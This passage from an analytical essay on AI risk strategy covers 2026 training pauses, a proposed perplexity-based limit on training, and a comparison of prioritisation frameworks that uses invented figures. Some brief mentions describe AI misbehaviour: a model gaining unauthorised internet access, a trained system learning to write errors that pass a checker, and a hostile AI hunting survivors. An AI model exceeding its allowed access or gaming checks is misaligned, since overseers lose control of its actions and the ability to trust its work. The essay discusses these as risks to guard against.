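Byrnes doubts that it does. He thinks there may already be more than enough computing power for a fast final stage once somebody knows how to build AGI, and that it is very hard to predict which obstacle will hold up progress at each point. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support every way of hurrying. Building data centres, for example, could shorten the final stage, because more chips would be available when somebody found the right algorithms.

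Another commenter offered a different reason to reach AGI early. If three companies had the best models and one of them cared mainly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. Two years later, eight companies might have the best models, and the share might be an eighth. This assumes that companies' priorities don't change. OpenAI reported that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, growing faster after the Hugging Face incident. This figure covers only human effort at one company, and capabilities research may have grown too. But it suggests that visible danger can lead companies to put more effort into safety, so the share needn't keep falling as AGI gets closer.

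### Deliberate delay in 2026

Calls for delay in 2026 included the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's appeal for an extra year or two. In the example at the start of this section, two extra years raise the chance of survival from 90% to nearly 92%. If AI risk instead fell during those two years at the rates Bostrom assumes for a late pause, it would drop to about 5%, and the chance of survival would be about 95%. The timing of a delay may therefore matter more than an extra year of it.

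OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 23 October the company said it had resumed training, after tightening security and barring internet access.

By late November, both leading companies had delayed work again, but there was no general halt. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an Exame article relaying an Axios investigation, reports that OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Anthropic had delayed a stage of training to improve security. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced either step for its next generation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17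 November. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company announced wider access to its Astra models through a coding tool owned by SpaceX.

These events show that a company can stop training for a few weeks to fix a particular security problem. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year or more to work out how to align the next system. A security team can tell when it has cut off a model's internet access, but researchers may not know when they have solved alignment.

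On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that all the leading companies would share. They would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the level partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

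Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a start date. Pachocki did say that companies might need, for example, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning before they cross the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure success or who would verify it.

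Differences in how companies divide text into tokens would also distort the measure. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well but the second divides it into twice as many tokens, the second model's average −log *p* per token will be half as large. Anthropic would therefore seem closer to a common limit than it was. Measuring per character instead should remove most of this difference.

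Progress that perplexity doesn't measure may be harder to deal with. Companies train a model to predict text and then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

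Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit as a start but worry that companies would keep improving their algorithms while it was in force and could then catch up quickly when it ended. To use invented numbers, if a limit holds capabilities still for 12 months and companies return to the old trend three months after it ends, they will make 15 months of progress in those three months. A danger that was six months away when the limit began would arrive after about 13 months, giving people about seven more months to prepare. But a warning sign that would have come three months before the danger would come only about 18 days before it. A danger that was two years away would arrive on its original date.

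Larsen and colleagues think the extra time could still be worthwhile, and that companies might lift the limit gradually or keep it. They would prefer to restrict progress in algorithms as well. Scher and colleagues also want this, but on a much larger scale. On 2 December, Larsen and colleagues were still analysing the limit as a proposal and urging companies to adopt it.

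## How phase-based rankings compare with other frameworks

Someone can decide whether to campaign for such a limit without first dividing the AI transition into phases. Funders and researchers can choose their work in other ways, most of which give time a much smaller role.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The method that Hadshar, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt depart from when they defer important and neglected questions is ITN, which ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find good causes for donors. Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version the next year, with three ratios:

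importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person or dollar increases a field's resources. One recruit adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.01% to a field of 10,000.

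80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts the ratios into points, so that users can add instead of multiplying. Every two points represent a factor of ten. A field with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with 10,000 gets 4. The career advice organization is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are at least 4 points apart, a hundredfold difference. It treats a gap of 3 points or fewer as a close call. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so malaria will look better than global health.

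The usual score counts the people and money devoted to a problem today. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some problems will receive much more effort later, and says it has no general way to allow for this.

### Future work as part of neglectedness

If returns are logarithmic, a scorer can allow for it by replacing today's workforce with all the work that people and AI will have done by the time anyone needs the answer. The multiplier M from Ord's deferral formula makes the same correction to an existing score. On the points scale, the correction is

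change in score = 2 × log₁₀(M)

If AI has a 50% chance of multiplying the work by 100 in time, the problem loses 0.6 points. At 90% it loses 1.9 points, and at 99% it loses 3.4, which is still less than the 4-point gap at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another. The prospect of AI help can therefore reorder problems with similar scores, but it will rarely overturn a very large lead.

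Phase may matter about as much as tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability usually varies by no more than 4 points, or a factor of 100, if returns are roughly logarithmic.

Future work can also be a reason to start now, if today's work brings it about. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with work for AI arriving in the five decades after that. In his first model, today's work has no effect on how much others do later, while in his second it makes the whole field permanently larger. Using median guesses from a few colleagues, he found that work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI in the first model, but only two-thirds as valuable in the second. The guesses are now out of date, but the comparison shows that a scorer has to decide whether the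 future workforce would exist without today's work.

In principle, a phase framework adds nothing to a sufficiently careful estimate of importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN), because that estimate could include every consideration about timing. But the scorer would have to change more than neglectedness to include them. Tractability would have to mean the share of the problem that extra work solves in time, since a thousand researchers who start in year six can't help meet a deadline in year five.

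Logarithmic returns also fit some projects badly. For example, a partly negotiated treaty may be worth nothing. The EA Forum page describes a variant by MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with *leverage*, which is how existing work affects the value of additional work. This variant can handle constant or increasing returns, so it better suits projects with long lead times.

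Enabling work is also awkward to rank because scoring it alone misses the value it adds elsewhere, as when better checking of AI research makes ten other problems easier. 80,000 Hours would ideally count such benefits under importance, but a scorer has to think of them first, and a phase plan makes that more likely. The plan also gives a date or event at which to reconsider a deferred problem. However, the timeliness tests don't measure a problem's size, so they can't show which of two urgent problems matters more.

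Dickens, in a review for the research organization Rethink Priorities, combines ITN with an explicit concern for short timelines. He prefers policy advocacy to technical safety research, mainly because it receives much less money, and thinks most current safety work best suits a world where transformative AI is at least two decades away. He largely sets aside AI welfare and several other problems, arguing that there is little benefit in starting on them now if transformative AI can help solve them, and little hope of solving them in time if it can't. He leans towards slowing AI down instead.

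The dilemma is weaker than it looks. If help has a 50% chance of arriving, work done now keeps about half its value. People can also do something useful about a problem such as AI consciousness without solving it, since a temporary rule might prevent a lasting mistake while research continues. Dickens says he is quite uncertain about leaving these problems out.

### Layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide up the course of a disaster instead of the history of AI. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

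p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose these are 20%, 50% and 2%, so that *p* is 0.2%. Cutting *e* by one percentage point halves the risk, while cutting *c* by one point lowers it by only a twentieth. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg therefore compare how many times people could afford to halve each probability. For a large asteroid, they would spend on deflection and food supplies, because the impact would be global from the start and *g* would stay close to 1. If the budget is big enough and every layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, they would fund all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

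People need a shelter only after prevention and response have failed, but they have to build it beforehand, so the layers don't show what order to do the work in.

A phase planner can still use the approach to decide what to watch. AI might help someone design a pathogen, which raises *c*, before it helps health services contain an outbreak, which lowers *g*. The overall risk would then rise for a while, even if AI eventually lowered both. A hostile AI is a different problem because it could anticipate survivors' plans and hunt for the survivors. That may leave *e* near 1 whatever people build. If so, most of the effort has to go into the first two layers.

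Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cover only extinction, and they don't say how to divide money between risks. They do discuss events that weaken several defences at once. A regional war, for example, might kill no one outside the region but make it harder for governments to cooperate against a pandemic.

### Lists without a ranking

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 directions for technical research but decline to rank them. They group the directions by whether one or several parties delegate work, and whether they delegate it to one AI system or several. Within each group, the research may help people understand, instruct or control the systems. For each direction, Critch and Krueger describe a scenario in which it would help, cite existing work to build on, and consider harmful side effects.

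Most phase frameworks do not discuss side effects, and generally treat a project as good once they have matched it to the right phase. For instance, a method for checking AI-written research could, if used in training, teach the next system to write errors that pass the check.

Critch and Krueger also argue that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. If they are right, people who treat AGI as the start of the danger may begin some of their safety work too late. A boundary tied to a specific dangerous ability would be better for deciding when to start that work.

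In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI companies, and information security. For each, he considers how a small improvement on the present situation could help, and whether a very large success could put the world in a good position even if the other three went badly. Information security mostly doesn't offer such a large success, but he includes it because he thinks a handful of excellent security staff could make a big difference. He uses neither a fixed schedule nor the formula from ITN, a framework that his earlier work led to.

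Karnofsky thinks most people can reasonably choose among the four options by personal fit. This makes sense if the options are of roughly similar value, since he expects each to help somewhat even without the others. The delegation loop is more fragile because a false assessment in one round can spoil the next. A list like Karnofsky's is therefore safer for someone who is unsure what will happen first, but it gives a funder little help in dividing a budget.

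The careful-company option is controversial. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and holds equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which may affect his judgment of it.

His picture of success does have two phases. People first build AI that is powerful but safe, at roughly human level, and then prevent anyone else from deploying a dangerous system. He uses these phases to explain how the four kinds of work could help, and he would pursue all four now.

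### Near-term and long-term

People in AI ethics often divide issues by when they are expected to arise. Near-term issues include biased decisions and privacy, and long-term issues include the control of superintelligence. This division doesn't rank the two groups, so people who favour one usually do so for another reason, such as better evidence or higher stakes.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for conflating four separate matters: how capable the AI systems are, when their effects will occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. For example, someone who studies police use of facial recognition may be concerned about how today's systems affect political freedom over decades.

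Phase frameworks avoid some of this confusion when they define a boundary by capability alone. They reintroduce it if they assume that dangers from more advanced AI are also later, larger and less certain. The break-ins of 2026 involved existing systems but raised a concern once classed as long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions also leave out a fifth, which is when the necessary work has to be done.

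Critch and Krueger expect some solutions for present-day systems, such as self-driving cars, to help with existential safety if they still work on more capable AI. A method that fails on more capable AI could give people false confidence.

### Six projects compared

The frameworks can produce very different priorities from the same facts. All the figures in this table are invented. The second column gives the percentage points of existential risk that a complete solution would remove.

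| Project | Risk removed | Share solved by doubling the work | People now | Chance of 100 times as much work in time | Needed in | Work takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen monitoring | 0.5 | 10% | 1,000 | 20% | 5 years | 4 years |
| Checking AI-written safety research | 2 | 10% | 200 | 10% | 2 years | 2 years |
| Brain emulation | 1 | 1% | 100 | 30% | 5 years | 20 years |
| Space-resource rules | 0.5 | 5% | 20 | 90% | 15 years | 9 years |
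| Interim AI welfare norms | 0.5 | 5% | 50 | 50% | 4 years | 2 years |
| Preventing great-power war | 2 | 2% | 10,000 | 10% | Any year | No end date |

For ITN, the value of one extra person on checking AI-written research is

0.02 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.00001

or a reduction in existential risk of 10 in a million. Multiplying by an M of 0.9 to allow for future work gives 9 in a million.

Three of the frameworks need some adaptation before they yield a ranking:

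- For the three-part list in *Humanity's Last Prowess*, the fields that the author singles out for more attention come first, then the other fields on the list.
- The timeliness tests only separate work that has a reason to start now from work that doesn't, so the ranking here goes by slack, with the least slack first.
- For defence in depth, the ranking compares what would happen if a government doubled the present effort on each project. This goes beyond what Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg propose, and it ignores the fact that doubling takes 10,000 people for war and 100 for brain emulation.

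The figures in brackets are reductions in existential risk per extra person, in millionths.

| Project | Three-part list | Timeliness | ITN today | ITN with future work | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen monitoring | Not listed | 3 | 5 (0.5) | 5 (0.4) | 2 |
| Checking AI-written safety research | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | 2 (10) | 1 (9) | 1 |
| Brain emulation | Joint 1 | 6 | 4 (1) | 4 (0.7) | 4 |
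| Space-resource rules | Not listed | 5 | 1 (12.5) | 3 (1.4) | Not covered |
| Interim AI welfare norms | Not listed | 4 | 3 (5) | 2 (2.5) | Not covered |
| Preventing great-power war | 3 | Joint 1 | 6 (0.04) | 6 (0.04) | 3 |

War and brain emulation both range from joint first to last across the frameworks. War prevention has no slack because war could break out in any year, but it comes last under ITN because 10,000 people already work on it and one more adds very little. The two results are compatible, since urgent work can already have enough people doing it. A small foundation should probably follow ITN here, while a government that employs many of those 10,000 people should make sure they carry on. War would score higher under both ITN and defence in depth if the figure for risk removed included more of the harm war does to other defences.

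Space-resource rules rank first under ITN because only 20 people work on them, but they drop to third in the phase-based ranking because AI will probably help before anyone needs the rules. They would return to first if the chance of that help were below about 28%, and would come second at 80%. The disagreement between MacAskill and the memo on deferral can be expressed as different estimates of this chance. MacAskill would presumably give a lower estimate for the clause he wants governments to adopt soon, whereas the memo addresses the whole question of how to divide up space.

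Brain emulation is a top priority on the three-part list, which gives no estimate of how long it would take. It has a long lead time and needs many steps in sequence, so it passes two of the timeliness tests. But if it takes 20 years and the deadline is five years away, it ranks last. If AI help arrives in year three, the remaining 17 years of work have to be done in two, which requires a speed-up of 8.5 times. Without an early start, the required speed-up is 10 times. Starting now therefore improves the odds of finishing in time only if the speed-up is between 8.5 and 10 times.

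The three-part list omits interim AI welfare norms and space-resource rules because its author is concerned with survival and technology. Defence in depth omits them because neither project would do much to prevent extinction. They count under ITN here because existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A scorer who accepted Dickens's dilemma would estimate that people can solve almost none of the AI welfare problem in time, and would therefore rank the norms at the bottom.

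Pathogen monitoring is a more surprising omission from the three-part list, since a pandemic could prevent people from surviving until AGI. It ranks high under defence in depth because doubling the current effort would achieve a lot, but low under ITN because one more person adds little to a field of 1,000.

Checking AI-written safety research ranks at or near the top in every column, but this depends on the assumption that doubling the work would solve 10% of the problem. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about how hard such research is to judge, 1% might be more realistic. The value of checking would then be 0.9 in a million after allowing for future work, putting it third.

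By 80,000 Hours' standard, most of the gaps in the ITN columns are close calls. In the column for today, only war is more than 100 times behind any other project. Reasonable changes to the inputs could reorder most of the rest, so for careful users, the choice of framework may matter less than the estimates.

### Whether the path of technology is fixed

All of these rankings assume that AGI is coming. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the most influential work on existential risk treats dangerous technologies as products of near-automatic progress. They cite Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development stops. Researchers who think this way look for ways to prepare for a technology and seldom consider how to stop it.

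They point out that most scholars of science and technology reject such determinism, and that governments have sometimes stopped pursuing a technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited the hostile use of weather modification, and it seems to have limited further research. This is encouraging but weak evidence about AI, because companies and governments expect to gain far more from AI than they did from making rain.

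The criticism applies fully to *Humanity's Last Prowess*, which has a list for enabling AGI but doesn't cover declining to build it. It applies only partly to *Which questions can't we punt?*, which assumes that AI labour will arrive but also recommends studying how to influence which effects of AI come first. It doesn't apply to Scher and colleagues, who want governments to halt the progress that would lead to the next phase.

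Defenders of phase models can therefore reply that people can try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, they could speed up AI tools for negotiation so that governments have them before superintelligence is built. This is a form of differential technological development, which Cremer and Kemp object to. They doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which unbuilt technologies will be more dangerous. They also see no reason to think that carefully speeding up some technologies and slowing others is easier than banning the dangerous ones.

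The first objection also counts somewhat against bans, because a government has to know what to prohibit, but a broad ban requires less precision than a preferred order. The second objection is stronger against slowing technologies down than against speeding them up. A charity can pay for better negotiation tools without anyone's permission, but it can't slow a competitor's training run. If the plan depends on dangerous AI arriving later, it needs the same kind of enforcement as a ban.

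Cremer and Kemp also emphasize the dangers of enforcement. Governments have often kept powers they took during emergencies, and they could use the threat of extinction to justify almost any measure. A ban that required officials to monitor every large collection of chips would need limits on what else they could do with that access.

Anyone who takes the possibility of a long halt in AI development seriously should also be slower to defer work on dangers that would continue during the halt, such as war or pathogens that people can make with existing tools. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of providing a hundredfold increase in work on such a problem if development continues, and there is a 30% chance of a long halt, during which no such help would come. The overall chance of help is then 63%. M rises from 0.11 to 0.38, so work done now is about three and a half times as valuable as it would be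 with no chance of a halt. The case is different for a problem that advanced AI itself would create, such as the treatment of vast numbers of digital beings, because a halt would delay the deadline as well as the help.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism also applies to Ord's three steps, although these don't depend on AGI. They argue that humanity can't know whether it has secured its potential until it decides what that potential is, and Ord leaves that decision to the long reflection. They accept that nearly everyone would want to prevent extinction, so the objection is weak against pathogen monitoring. It is stronger against rules for distant galaxies, because the value of those rules depends on what people think the future is for.

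Their remedy is to give the public much more say over which risks are worth taking. Public deliberation is slow, and AI advice may not make it much faster, because people need time to hear one another and change their minds. It would also have to happen early, because once companies have built AGI, citizens can no longer decide against building it.
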